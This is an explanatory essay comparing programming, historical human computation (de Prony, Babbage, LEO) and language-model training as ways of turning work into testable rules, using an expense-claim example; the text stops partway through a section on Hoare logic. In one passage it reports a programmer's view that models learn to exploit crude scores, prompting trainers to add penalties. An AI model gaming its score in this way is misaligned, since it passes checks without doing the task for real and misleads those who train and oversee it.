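# Is automating work by turning it into testable rules new? Programming, software automation and language models compared

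## What does it mean to turn work into testable rules?

Formalising work means describing it so exactly that something without judgement can do it or check it. Someone has to do this before a machine can take the work over. People formalised work for clerks long before they did it for computers, and programmers have done it for a living since the 1950s. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now put much of their effort into one version of it. They write down what a good result looks like in some line of work, have a model make many attempts, score the attempts automatically and adjust the model towards what scored well.

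Some programmers regard turning work into testable rules as programming under a new name, while some machine-learning researchers consider it an entirely different activity. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "turning work into rules" covers several things that a person can do separately. A small office task is enough to show the differences.

When an employee pays for a hotel and meals on a work trip and claims the money back, a clerk decides whether to approve the claim. PYMNTS's *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time* (2026) describes AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) taking over expense reporting at mid-sized firms. Suppose one such firm wants a machine to make the clerk's decision as well.

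### An expense claim, written three ways

The firm could start by writing down what the clerk does:

1. If the employee has attached no receipt, reject the claim.
2. If the expense is a meal that cost more than $60, reject it.
3. If the date on the receipt falls outside the trip, reject it.
4. Otherwise, pay.

This is a **procedure**, a statement of the steps to take, in order, including what to do in each foreseen case. Real procedures are longer but similar. *Claiming Reimbursement* (2025), part of the US government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR), requires federal employees who travel for work to supply receipts for lodging and for anything else over $75, give their dates of arrival and departure, and file within five working days of the trip's end. The agency may refuse an item that lacks its receipt. A new clerk or a short program could apply most of these rules.

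The procedure treats everyone alike, and an employee whose claim fails can find out which step it failed. But it covers only the cases its writer foresaw. It also checks evidence of a purchase rather than the purchase itself, so a good forgery passes step 1 as easily as a real receipt. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that AI has quickly become the most common way to fake a receipt, ahead of the templates that people used to get from dubious websites.

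Alternatively, the firm could write no steps at all and pull old claims out of the filing cabinet.

| Past claim | Clerk's decision |
|---|---|
| $42 dinner on a Tuesday, mid-trip, with receipt | Pay |
| $42 dinner on a Tuesday, mid-trip, no receipt | Reject |
| $64 dinner on a Thursday, with receipt; the airline had cancelled the flight home | Pay |
| $38 lunch on a Saturday, with receipt; the conference ended on Friday and the flight home left on Sunday | Reject |

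Each row is a **test**, which is one case with a way to tell whether the result is acceptable. In this table, the way to tell is to compare the machine's decision with the clerk's. A **checker** is any automatic means of judging a result, such as a program that makes this comparison. Software testers call it an oracle, and machine-learning researchers call it a verifier or grader. The research group Epoch AI describes such graders in the simulated workplaces where models now train. In one, a copy of Excel, the model has to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares that table with a reference solution.

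The four-step procedure gives the same answer as the clerk on only two of the four rows. It rejects the $64 dinner, which the clerk paid for, and approves the Saturday lunch, which the clerk refused. The old claims therefore include exceptions that are missing from the procedure because the clerk never stated them as policy, but they don't include the clerk's reasons. "Pay for anything with a receipt, except on Saturdays" fits all four rows, but it would be a bad rule for a firm that exhibits at weekend trade fairs. Any careless mistakes the clerk made would also be marked as correct answers in the table.

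The firm's third option is to ask an experienced clerk what makes a claim good and how much each factor matters. The clerk's answers become a **rubric**, a weighted list of criteria that someone who knows the work writes for scoring results. Suppose the firm pays any claim that scores at least 75 points.

| Criterion | Points available | $64 airport dinner | Saturday lunch | $200 dinner with a good story |
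|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt is legible and matches the amount | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Cost is reasonable for the place | 25 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Date and place fit the itinerary | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Employee has explained anything unusual | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **70** | **75** |

The rubric gives the right result for the airport dinner and the Saturday lunch, for reasons the clerk would recognise. But it also approves a $200 dinner that scored zero on cost, because points in one row make up for points missing in another. The firm could fix this by setting a minimum for every row, which would reintroduce part of the procedure. A person or a model would still have to decide whether a cost is "reasonable for the place". The same kind of rubric can score the machine's work as well as the employee's, with points for detecting that the lunch was on a Saturday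 and for querying it before refusing the claim.

Suppose an employee flies to a two-day conference that has nothing to do with their job, keeps every receipt, stays under every limit and files on time. Under the procedure, the firm would pay the claim, and the claim would get full marks on the rubric. The old claims would help only if the clerk recorded why each person travelled, and the clerk may well have settled that in a conversation with the person's manager. The firm can add a row to the rubric for "the trip had a reasonable purpose", but someone still has to judge whether it did.

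Regulators of real expenses fill this gap with open-ended language. The General Services Administration's *Federal Travel Regulation* (2025), the rulebook for US federal travel, combines fixed limits with requirements that expenses be "essential to the transaction of official business" and that employees take the same care as a prudent person travelling privately. Both kinds of rule can appear in the same list. An agency may approve business class when a journey to or from a place outside the continental United States has a scheduled flight time of more than 14 hours, and it may also approve a better seat when its mission requires one. An official can check the flight time against a timetable, but has to know the agency's mission to judge what it requires. When the General Services Administration rewrote the regulation in December 2025, it removed a ranked order of preference among means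 of transport and left officials to choose whichever was most advantageous to the government.

Britain's Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which regulates what members of parliament spend on their parliamentary work, has moved the same way. IPSA (2025) told MPs that it was placing more weight on principles such as parliamentary purpose and value for money, partly to close "loopholes". A loophole here is a claim that meets every written rule but should still be refused. IPSA's *The Funding Scheme for MPs* (2026) also replaced a fixed 90-day deadline for claims with guidance on good practice. In *IPSA and the Nolan Principles*, Lloyd (2025), writing as IPSA's chair, wanted to leave "box-ticking" behind but gave MPs' high compliance as one of the reasons for relaxing the rules, so the change does not establish that the rules had failed. The 2026 scheme also still uses fixed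 numbers, and it raised the yearly cap on reward payments to an MP's staff member from £1,000 to £1,500.

### Saying how to do it and saying how to recognise it done

"Pay the expenses that were essential to official business, and no others" is a **specification**. It states what the result must be like, whereas a procedure gives the steps for producing it. The Source Academy edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* illustrates the difference with a standard example, the square root. The square root of *x* is the number *y* such that *y* ≥ 0 and *y*² = *x*. Anyone can use this definition to confirm that 3 is the square root of 9, but it gives almost no help in finding the square root of 2.

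Finding the square root of *x* requires a method, such as the one Heron of Alexandria gave in the first century. One guesses a number *y*, divides *x* by it, and averages the guess with the quotient. If *x* is 2, a first guess of 1 gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Repeating the step with each result as the new guess gives 1.4167 and then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. The textbook calls knowledge of the definition declarative, or "what is", and knowledge of the method imperative, or "how to".

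A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A clerk may follow the four steps faithfully with no idea what they are for. Someone who can recognise a right answer can sometimes find one without a method, if guessing is quick enough to allow many attempts. For example, someone who knows only the definition of a square root can look for the square root of 2 by trying 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The 1,414th guess is 1.414, and its square is within a thousandth of 2.

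That depends on the check being right, and a check is often a simplified version of the specification. The textbook's program stops when the square of its guess is within 0.001 of *x*. Given 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01, it returns about 0.032, more than three times the correct answer. The program accepts this guess because 0.032 squared is about 0.001, which is within 0.001 of 0.0001. The definition of a square root is correct, but the check's tolerance, which suits ordinary numbers, is far too loose for tiny ones.

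Software testers have precise terms for such failures. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares a real checker *D* with an ideal judge *G* that always gives the right answer. The checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is right (*D* ⇒ *G*) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right (*G* ⇒ *D*). The firm's receipt, limit and date rules, used to check claims, are unsound because they accept the irrelevant conference and incomplete because they reject the airport dinner. According to the survey, no checker can in general be both sound and complete, and nobody has access to *G* outside trivial cases.

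Barr and colleagues also allow for checkers that return a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the behaviour is acceptable. A rubric score looks similar, but it is a share of the marks available. The $200 dinner's 75 points don't mean there is a 75% chance that the firm ought to pay. Where no automatic checker will do, Barr and colleagues rely on a person who knows the informal expectations and norms. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, goes further and treats all oracles as heuristics, useful guides that sometimes point to the wrong decision. That is one reason Kaner gives for calling skilled testing complex rather than routine.

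Recognising a good result is also not always easier than producing one. A column from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares two cases. Finding the factors of a very large number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer by multiplying. An AI-written biography of the software developer Tim Bray took little effort to produce, but it contained subtle errors that only Bray could notice. Checking the purpose of a business trip is more like checking the biography, because the traveller knows the purpose and the manager may know it, but the receipts don't show it.

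### What "programming has always done this" could mean

The claim that programmers have always turned work into testable rules can mean three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

**The claim about steps** is that people have always automated work by writing down how to do it. The labour economist Autor (2014) makes a strong version of this claim in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, arguing that a programmer must first fully understand the sequence of steps in a task and then write a program that makes the machine simulate them. On this account, a computer running a payroll follows nearly the same procedure that clerks once followed by hand. The claim would fail if machines took over work whose steps nobody had stated. Autor already saw researchers attempting this in 2014, with programs that use examples to infer the rules people apply tacitly,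 without being able to put them into words.

**The claim about checks** is that people have always automated work by writing down how to recognise a good result. In the expense firm example, this means the filing cabinet and not the numbered list. Showing that old programs came with tests would not be enough to establish the claim, because a test can either catch mistakes in steps a programmer has already written or replace those steps, so that the machine has to find its own way to pass. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that supplies AI laboratories with evaluations (sets of tasks with a means of scoring them), so he has an obvious interest in the second use. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (2025), he calls building evaluations the primary barrier to applying AI agents across the economy, and describes them as "the new PRD". A PRD, or product requirements document, tells a company's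 programmers what to build. The comparison links evaluations to this older practice but also presents them as its replacement.

**The claim about effort** is that writing all this down takes as much work and skill as it ever did. It could be false even if the other two claims were true. If a clerk can pick out forty old claims in an afternoon, and the equivalent program once took a specialist a month, then something important has changed, whatever the activity is called. The programmer Timbs offers a reason to doubt that the saving is so large. When a model learns to exploit a crude score, its trainers add conditions and penalties, which moves more of the specification into the score. On this view, the labour has moved into writing the score. But the argument only concerns where the work goes and includes no measurement of how much there is. Settling the question would require knowing who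 writes the checks, how long they take and what they have to know.

A programmer might find the current wave familiar because a description exact enough to produce working software tends to turn into code. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), citing database fields and pseudocode in a specification that OpenAI had published for AI agents to build from. Writing the expense rubric would raise the same tedious questions as writing the procedure, such as whether a bar bill counts as a meal and which time zone determines the date.

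A machine-learning researcher might reply that nobody writes the steps any more. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the researcher Andrej Karpathy describes specifying an objective and then searching for a neural network that meets it. The check, once used only to inspect a program that someone had written, therefore now shapes the program itself. The resulting method may be one that no programmer could have written down.

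## Was work turned into rules before there were computers?

People wrote exact rules for other people to follow long before any machine could follow them. In the early 1790s the French revolutionary government was introducing the metric system, and its reformers divided the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, which meant that anyone using the new degrees needed new trigonometric tables. The government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who ran the national land survey (the Cadastre), to produce them, along with the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so astronomers, navigators and surveyors relied on tables of them.

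Looking back in 1824, de Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, wrote that he could not have hoped to live long enough to finish by the usual methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, doubts parts of this story, since de Prony said he was then teaching at a school that didn't yet exist. But a staff list from 1795 does put mathematicians and computers in separate sections. (A computer, until the middle of the twentieth century, was usually a person who calculated for a living.)

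| Group | Size, according to de Prony | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre | 4 or 5 | Chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers |
| Skilled calculators | 7 or 8 | Turned the formulas into numbers, filled in the top row of each sheet and checked the finished sheets |
| Computers | 70 or 80 | Filled in the rows below by adding and subtracting |

The third group was probably much smaller than de Prony remembered. Roegel puts it at 20 or 25 people at most, and a rough calculation supports him. The project needed about 400,000 values, each calculated twice. At 100 correct values per person per day, that comes to 8,000 days of work, or 16 people for 500 days. Some of the group were hairdressers who had lost their trade when the Revolution changed the fashion in hair. Later writers emphasized them, but Roegel suspects there were only two or three.

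### How a formula becomes a column of additions

The **method of differences** let people who could only add and subtract produce logarithms. The formula *x*² + *x* + 41 shows how it works.

| *x* | *x*² + *x* + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 10 | 2 |

Each first difference is a value minus the value above it, and each second difference is a first difference minus the one above it. The second difference is always 2, because going from *x* to *x* + 1 raises the formula's value by 2*x* + 2, which grows by 2 at every step. Someone who has the last row can therefore find the next value without the formula. They add 2 to 10 to get 12, then add 12 to 71 to get 83, the correct value for *x* = 6.

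The differences also expose mistakes. If a copyist writes 54 in place of 53, the second differences become 2, 3, 0, 3, and anyone can see that something is wrong without knowing the right value. A computer who adds 6 to 47, gets 54 and carries on correctly will make every later value one too high, ending with 72 instead of 71. A supervisor who has worked out the last value from the formula can detect this mistake without redoing the additions.

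De Prony's second group calculated the logarithm of every 200th number, along with several orders of differences. The third group filled in the logarithms in between by treating the last difference as constant, which it nearly is over a short stretch. Small errors in the starting row grew quickly. By Roegel's formula, an error of one unit in the first difference becomes 200 units after 200 rows, and one in the second difference becomes 19,900. The later columns of differences therefore carried extra decimal places. At the end of each run, the second group could compare the result with the next starting value.

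By de Prony's count, at most 1% of the 2.3 million numbers in the tables came from formulas, and the rest came from what he called manufacturing. His human computers each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. He also said that the people with the most limited intelligence produced the sheets with the fewest errors, though he gave no figures for this.

### Where the rules and checks fell short

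De Prony had two workshops do all the calculations separately so that their results could be checked against each other. Both sets of tables survive in Paris, and Roegel compared samples from them. Outside the first 10,000 logarithms, an error in one set almost always appears in the other. Two people would be unlikely to make some of these errors independently. Roegel infers that when the workshops disagreed, someone redid one of the calculations until the results matched, which made the sets identical without ensuring that they were correct.

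Hardly anyone seems to have compared the two sets of the first 10,000 logarithms. The last four digits match in only six of 120 sampled logarithms. These discrepancies did little harm because the numbers have 19 decimal places and de Prony needed only 12.

The instructions were also less complete than the pin factory story suggests, and they left some decisions to the workers even though the work was only adding and subtracting. A worker could round each difference before adding it, or carry an extra digit and round later, which was more accurate. Roegel found both methods in the tables, with no clear rule for choosing between them. He also looked for the size of mismatch that would make workers redo the end of a run, but couldn't find a consistent one. De Prony's workers may never have had a fixed tolerance like the one in the square-root program described earlier.

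The human computers finished the main tables around 1796, but the government never printed them in full, partly because the collapse of the paper currency ruined the contract with the printer. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) treats the tables as a white elephant. The way the work was organised had more influence than the tables themselves.

### Babbage replaces the third group

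The English mathematician Charles Babbage realised that a machine could do everything the third group did. In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, he estimated that it would reduce the staff for a project like de Prony's from 96 people to 12. He had already built a small model of this machine, the Difference Engine, and demonstrated it by calculating values of *x*² + *x* + 41. In one trial, it produced thirty values in two and a half minutes. Babbage proposed to check each page as de Prony's second group had checked each run, by comparing the last number with one calculated beforehand.

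Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, described three clocks for readers who doubted that a machine could do arithmetic. Clock A holds a value, B the first difference and C the second. Each time B strikes, A's hand moves forward one division, and each time C strikes, B's hand does the same. The hands start at 1, 3 and 2, and someone pulls a string on each clock in turn. A strikes once, B strikes three times and moves A to 4, and C strikes twice and moves B to 5. In the next three rounds, A strikes the square numbers 4, 9 and 16.

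The same book gives an economic reason for breaking work into steps. If one person does a whole job, the employer has to pay for the skill the hardest step requires, even during the easiest step. Babbage calculated that pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much if a factory's best-paid pin maker made each one from start to finish, even if that took no longer. He applied the same reasoning to mental work, where an employer who separates the additions from the rest of the mathematics doesn't have to pay a mathematician to add. On this account, employers had a reason to turn work into simple steps even if they never expected a machine to do them.

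Babbage never completed the full Difference Engine. According to *Automatic Computation*, construction ended in 1833, when Babbage's engineer Joseph Clement dismissed his men. The following year the science writer Dionysius Lardner published *The calculating engine*, which argued that errors spoiled even the tables on which governments had spent the most money. *Automatic Computation* identifies Lardner's article as the source of the habit of presenting the engine mainly as a way to prevent errors, whereas Babbage's own writings also stress the saving in labour.

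A calculating machine could prevent slips in addition, but not errors caused by a wrong starting number. *The Analytical Engine* (1910) reports that Babbage's son Henry twice used a machine to print multiples of π, but the machine had the wrong value of π both times, so all the multiples were wrong. Babbage had warned Davy of a similar problem with human computers, who would agree on the same errors if they worked independently but consulted the same faulty tables.

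### Offices full of human computers

Without a working engine, observatories, almanac offices and armies went on hiring people to calculate. In *When Computers Were Human* (2005), the historian David Alan Grier describes many of these offices. One of the largest was the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. Many of its several hundred workers knew little arithmetic, so the planners gave each group one kind of operation. The first group didn't need to understand negative numbers, because workers wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red. The group added numbers of the same colour, and if the colours differed, it handed the sheet to the second group, which subtracted.

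Duplicate calculation remained a common check, and it still depended on keeping the computers apart. The computers for Britain's *Nautical Almanac* worked from home, and around 1770 its director, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed two whose results agreed perfectly because they had copied from each other. The job title "computer" lasted into the Second World War. Autor notes that it was often the title of people who did the kind of calculations that punched-card machines performed at Los Alamos for the first nuclear weapons.

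The historian Lorraine Daston separates two kinds of rule in *Rules: A Short History of What We Live By* (2022). A thick rule comes with examples and exceptions, and applying it takes judgement. A thin rule can be applied without judgement, but only where someone has made the cases uniform enough. The black and red ink is an example of that preparation. Daston has also argued that calculation was once considered a sign of intelligence, but lost prestige as it passed to poorly paid workers and then to machines.

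These offices are strong evidence for the claim about steps, because the planners wrote procedures exact enough for people who didn't know what the results were for, and Babbage designed a machine to carry out nearly the same procedure. They are weaker evidence for the claim about checks. Comparing the last number in a column could show that someone had made a mistake, but nobody used that comparison to discover how to calculate a logarithm.

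### Taylor's cards and the gauge

Factories developed procedures and checks separately. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who began timing machinists in the 1880s, concentrated on procedures. In his time studies, an investigator divided a job into small movements and timed several skilled workers at each with a stopwatch. The investigator then discarded the movements that seemed useless, combined the quickest of those left into a single method, and added time for rest and delays. A planning office wrote the method on an instruction card. For a lathe job, the card might give the tool, the speed, the depth of cut and the time allowed for each operation.

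In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor described the manager's task as collecting what workers knew and "reducing this knowledge to rules, laws, and formulae". As with de Prony's tables, the finished rules relied on some judgement that was not visible in them. The economist Robert Hoxie, who investigated 35 workshops for a federal commission, concluded in 1915 that the times set for tasks depended heavily on the person timing them, who had to choose which workers to time and how much rest to allow.

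The **go/no-go gauge** tests the finished part and leaves the method to the worker. Suppose a factory needs a steel shaft half an inch thick and can accept anything from 0.498 to 0.502 inches. The gauge is a piece of hard metal with two gaps, one 0.502 inches wide and the other 0.498. A good shaft passes through the first gap but not the second. An inspector can use the gauge without taking measurements or knowing anything about lathes.

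American government armouries used gauges from the early nineteenth century so that soldiers could repair one gun with parts from another. John Hall, who made rifles at the Harpers Ferry armoury in Virginia, used more than sixty. Early gauges mostly compared a part with a model, and gauges with two limits became common later. A gauge can be unsound, in the sense software testers now use. An oval shaft may pass if the inspector tries the gauge in only one direction, and a shaft made of steel that is too soft may also pass.

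A reliable check can change who does the work and where. *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* says that needle makers could send some steps out to workers' cottages only because they had a "sure and quick method of knowing" that the work was good. Merchants who bought calico from home weavers had no such method. A few weavers cheated, so the merchants' agents had to examine every piece. Merchants could avoid that expense by buying from a large manufacturer, because one bad delivery would hurt its reputation more than cheating could benefit it.

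Gauges fit the claim about checks better than Taylor's cards do, because the factory specified the result and left the steps open. But someone still had to know how to make the shaft, and rejecting bad shafts helped produce good ones only if a machinist used the rejections to adjust the lathe.

### Who controls a craft once it is written down

Skilled workers objected to Taylor's cards from the start. In 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, walked out when an officer had one of them timed, and from 1915 Congress barred the army from spending money on stopwatch studies. An editorial in the moulders' union journal argued that a craftsman's bargaining power came from his knowledge. It warned that if employers gathered that knowledge and handed it back as small, separate instructions, he would keep his job but they would have little reason to pay him well.

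Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, developed this into a general theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that management under capitalism tends to separate the planning of work from its execution. Managers collect the workers' knowledge, move the planning into an office, and then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of the work. Braverman had good evidence that this was deliberate, because Taylor had written that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". He also drew on Babbage's pin factory. If dividing a craft lets an employer pay less for most of its parts, the employer has a reason to divide it even when that saves no time. The same dispute arose over machine tools that recorded a machinist's movements, and it applies to the professionals whom AI companies now pay to write rubrics.

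Taylor replied that written methods spread skill and raised output, and that workers shared in the gains. A method that only the best craftsman knows is lost when he leaves, but if it is written on a card, a beginner can learn it. Taylor reported that labourers moving materials in the yards of Bethlehem Steel went from 16 tons a day each to 59, while their average daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.88. He also described how the builder Frank Gilbreth cut the motions needed to lay a brick from eighteen to five and raised output from 120 bricks an hour to 350. Taylor was promoting his own system, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are accurate, each labourer in the yard moved more than three times as much for about 60% more pay, and the workforce fell from between 400 and 600 to about 140, which is what the moulders had feared.

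## How does programming turn work into rules, and how much of it was ever tested?

Offices had their own version of Taylor's planning department. At J. Lyons and Company, a British caterer with about 200 teashops, the mathematician John Simmons and his team spent the 1920s and 1930s studying and redesigning clerical procedures. The firm had good reason to care about paperwork because it handled tens of thousands of small sales a day and made a fraction of a penny on each (Land, 2000, *The first business computer*).

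In 1947 two of Simmons's managers came back from a tour of American computers, which scientists and the military were using for calculations, and proposed that Lyons get one for its offices. They predicted in their report that a computer could cope with any variation in clerical procedure, "provided the conditions which govern the variations is predetermined". In 1949 Lyons decided to build its own, the Lyons Electronic Office, or LEO.

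Predetermining those conditions is the core of **systems analysis**. An analyst finds out what an office does, decides which parts a computer should take over, and specifies the inputs, calculations and outputs.

### From the wages office to the code

Lyons intended payroll to be LEO's first job, but the 1947 report had described a computer payroll in only half a page. David Caminer, who ran the firm's Systems Research Office, had to work out the details. Aris (2000), in *Inventing Systems Engineering*, describes his method. Caminer agreed the aims with the managers who would use the system. He then specified every input, output and calculation, and drew flowcharts, which are diagrams of each step and each point where the path divides. Once the managers had signed the specification, his team worked out how to fit the system into the computer's small memory. Programmers wrote the program in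 machine code, the basic instructions that the hardware runs, and divided it into short stages with notes so that others could follow it.

Caminer couldn't just copy down what the clerks did, because some of their work didn't follow a procedure. A clerk who noticed something strange might correct it or ask somebody, whereas a computer would process it like anything else. Suppose a time card gives someone 400 hours in a week. A clerk would probably guess that the figure should be 40. An analyst has to set the number of hours above which the program rejects a card, and decide how a corrected card gets back in and whether the person gets any pay in the meantime. Lyons met this problem with its first regular program, which from November 1951 calculated the weekly value of each bakery's output, deliveries and stocks. The figures that came in had faults that clerks had always worked around by interpreting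 what was meant.

Other cases were closer to policy. The specification had to define exactly how to tax pay advanced before a holiday. Caminer left team bonuses out of the system as "a bridge too far".

None of the first LEO's original programs had come to light by November 2011, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Programming and software for the LEO I computer* (2011). But part of a flowchart for teashop wages survives from December 1958, in a photograph that the museum behind the Centre for Computing History's *60900 Section of L14 Teashops Payroll Overall Flowchart* has put online. These wages were so complicated that Lyons computerised them late. The program worked out each person's pay twice, once at the rates in the Catering Wages Act and once at Lyons's own rates, and paid the greater amount. In modern notation, with invented rates in pence per hour, the central part might look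 like this:

```
act_pay   = 10 × ordinary_hours + 15 × overtime_hours
lyons_pay = 11 × ordinary_hours + 13 × overtime_hours
pay       = the larger of act_pay and lyons_pay
```

Someone who works 40 ordinary hours and 10 hours of overtime would earn 550 pence under the Act and 570 under Lyons's rates, so the program pays 570. But "pay whichever is greater" could also mean comparing the ordinary and overtime pay separately. The worker would then get 440 pence for the ordinary hours at Lyons's rate and 150 for the overtime at the Act's rate, or 590 in total. Two wages clerks could interpret the rule differently for years without noticing. A program has to use one interpretation, and if the analyst doesn't choose it, the programmer will.

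### How Lyons checked its programs

Computer time was scarce, so Caminer expected programmers to find their mistakes on paper. A second programmer checked each program before anyone ran it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes such systematic review as largely absent from the 1940s to the 1960s, which would make Lyons an exception. After this check, the programmer made up data to test every path through the program, including data it should reject. Real data from the department concerned came next. It was bulkier and more typical, but tested the logic less severely.

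The last and most tedious check was **parallel running**. After pilot runs that began in June 1953, LEO and the existing wages office calculated the same pay side by side, and staff compared the results and explained every difference. Mistakes by the wages office caused some of the differences. The first live payroll followed in February 1954, and by the summer LEO was calculating wages for 10,000 employees.

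Parallel running checked the new program against the old office's work, much as the expense firm's filing cabinet supplied past decisions for comparison. This was possible because people already did the job. Another LEO program suggested each teashop's orders for the following day, and Lyons had no earlier version to compare it with. The manageresses could check its suggestions instead, since they telephoned in any changes they wanted to make.

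Finished rules also took much less effort to reuse than to write. The car maker Ford asked the LEO team for a payroll of its own, and the first live run was in December 1955, only seven months after Caminer drafted the specification. Aris says the team copied much of the code from Lyons's payroll, so the saving in effort came from copying rules rather than from an easier way of stating them.

### From debugging to tests written first

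In *The Growth of Software Testing* (1988), the testers David Gelperin and Bill Hetzel divided the history of testing into five periods by its main purpose in each.

| Period | Years | Main purpose of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | To 1956 | Get the program to work, with no clear line between testing it and fixing it |
| Demonstration | 1957–1978 | Show that the program does what it should |
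| Destruction | 1979–1982 | Find errors |
| Evaluation | 1983–1987 | Measure quality throughout development |
| Prevention | From 1988 | Keep errors out by planning tests early |

Testing References' *The Software Testing Timeline* lists some events that explain these dates. In 1957 Charles Baker of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, distinguished testing a program from debugging it, which means finding and removing the cause of an error. The following year Gerald Weinberg formed the first dedicated test team, for Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. In 1979 Glenford Myers published *The Art of Software Testing*, which told testers to try to make programs fail. He reasoned that someone who sets out to show that a program works will tend to choose data it can handle.

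The periods describe what leading writers recommended better than what most programmers did. Lauesen (1979), in *Debugging Techniques*, still wrote "Debugging (or program testing)", 22 years after Baker had separated the two. Marick (1999), in *New Models for Test Development*, complained that people devised models of software development and added testing as an afterthought, although the period of prevention had supposedly begun eleven years earlier. Research also started late. *Searching publications on software testing* (2010) found no electronically available article on software testing from before 1962 and dated the first fairly deep theoretical work to around 1975. Lyons, however, was testing systematically before the period of demonstration began.

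Writing the test before the code is also an old idea. Daniel McCracken's 1957 textbook *Digital Computer Programming* advised programmers to work out a check case by hand before they began coding. The programmer Kent Beck, who made the practice famous as **test-driven development**, called it a rediscovery. In Beck's version, a programmer writes one small test, checks that it fails, writes just enough code to pass it, and tidies the code before writing the next test.

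For the teashop wages, the first test might check that 40 ordinary hours and 10 hours of overtime give 570 pence. Whoever writes it has to choose between 570 and 590 before any code exists. But passing one test is weak evidence that a program is correct, because a program that always returns 570 would pass. Beck suggested starting with a constant like this and then adding a second test that it fails. The method depends on a programmer who knows what the tests are for and wants the code to do more than pass them.

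Test-first programming spread after Beck published *Extreme Programming Explained* in 1999 and *Test-Driven Development: By Example* in 2002. Free tools such as JUnit, which Beck wrote with Erich Gamma, helped by letting programmers rerun hundreds of tests after every change. It became familiar during the 2000s, but most programmers never adopted it. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller and colleagues (2017) recorded how 2,443 software engineers used their programming tools over two and a half years. Half did no testing there, and few practised test-driven development. The recordings didn't cover tests that ran elsewhere, such as on a company's servers, so they probably understate testing as a whole. AI companies have since used collections of such tests to score models during training, but in test-driven development a person still writes the code.

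### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose a program takes one whole number, stored in 32 binary digits. The number can have 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion. A machine that runs a billion tests a second could try them all in just over four seconds. If the program takes two such numbers, there are 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the same machine would need about 585 years. A payroll program has far more than two inputs, and it carries totals forward from one week to the next.

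Testers therefore have to choose a sample. With the invented rates above, the two wage calculations agree when overtime is exactly half of ordinary hours, so a sensible tester would combine 40 ordinary hours with 19, 20 and 21 hours of overtime, where a mistake in the comparison is most likely to show up. Careful choices like this catch many errors but can't rule out the rest. As the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969, testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence.

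Even a well-chosen test is useless if nobody can tell whether the result is right. Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to check its output, or if the oracle exists in theory but is too difficult to use in practice. Many programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find answers they didn't have. LEO, for example, calculated how parts of aircraft would vibrate in flight, and checking one result by hand could take longer than writing the program. Other programs produce more output than anyone could inspect. Weyuker also warned that testers can be wrong about the right answer, in which case a correct program can fail the test.

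Weyuker suggested some partial remedies. Testers can run simple cases whose answers they know, reject results that are clearly implausible, or write a second program independently and compare the two. Comparison misses an error that both programs share, and Roegel found that the two sets of tables from de Prony's workshops often contained the same error. John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured this problem in 1986 by having 27 programmers write the same program from one specification and running every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than unrelated mistakes could explain.

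A tester can also check whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. The sine of *x* always equals the sine of π − *x*, so if the program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. But a program that answers 0 every time would pass this check.

### Proving a program correct

In June 1949, a few weeks after Lyons approved LEO, Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge about how to check a large program. He compared it to checking a long addition. If the person adding writes down the digit carried from each column, someone else can check each column separately. Turing proposed that programmers likewise write down what should be true at various points in the program, so that a checker can examine one section at a time. The computer scientist John McCarthy noted in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that Turing and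 John von Neumann had each proved a small program correct by this method, long before Robert Floyd published it in general form in 1967.

Tony Hoare gave the method its best-known notation in 1969. It consists of a **precondition**, a program and a **postcondition**:

```
{ gross ≥ deductions }
net := gross − deductions
{ net ≥ 0 }
```

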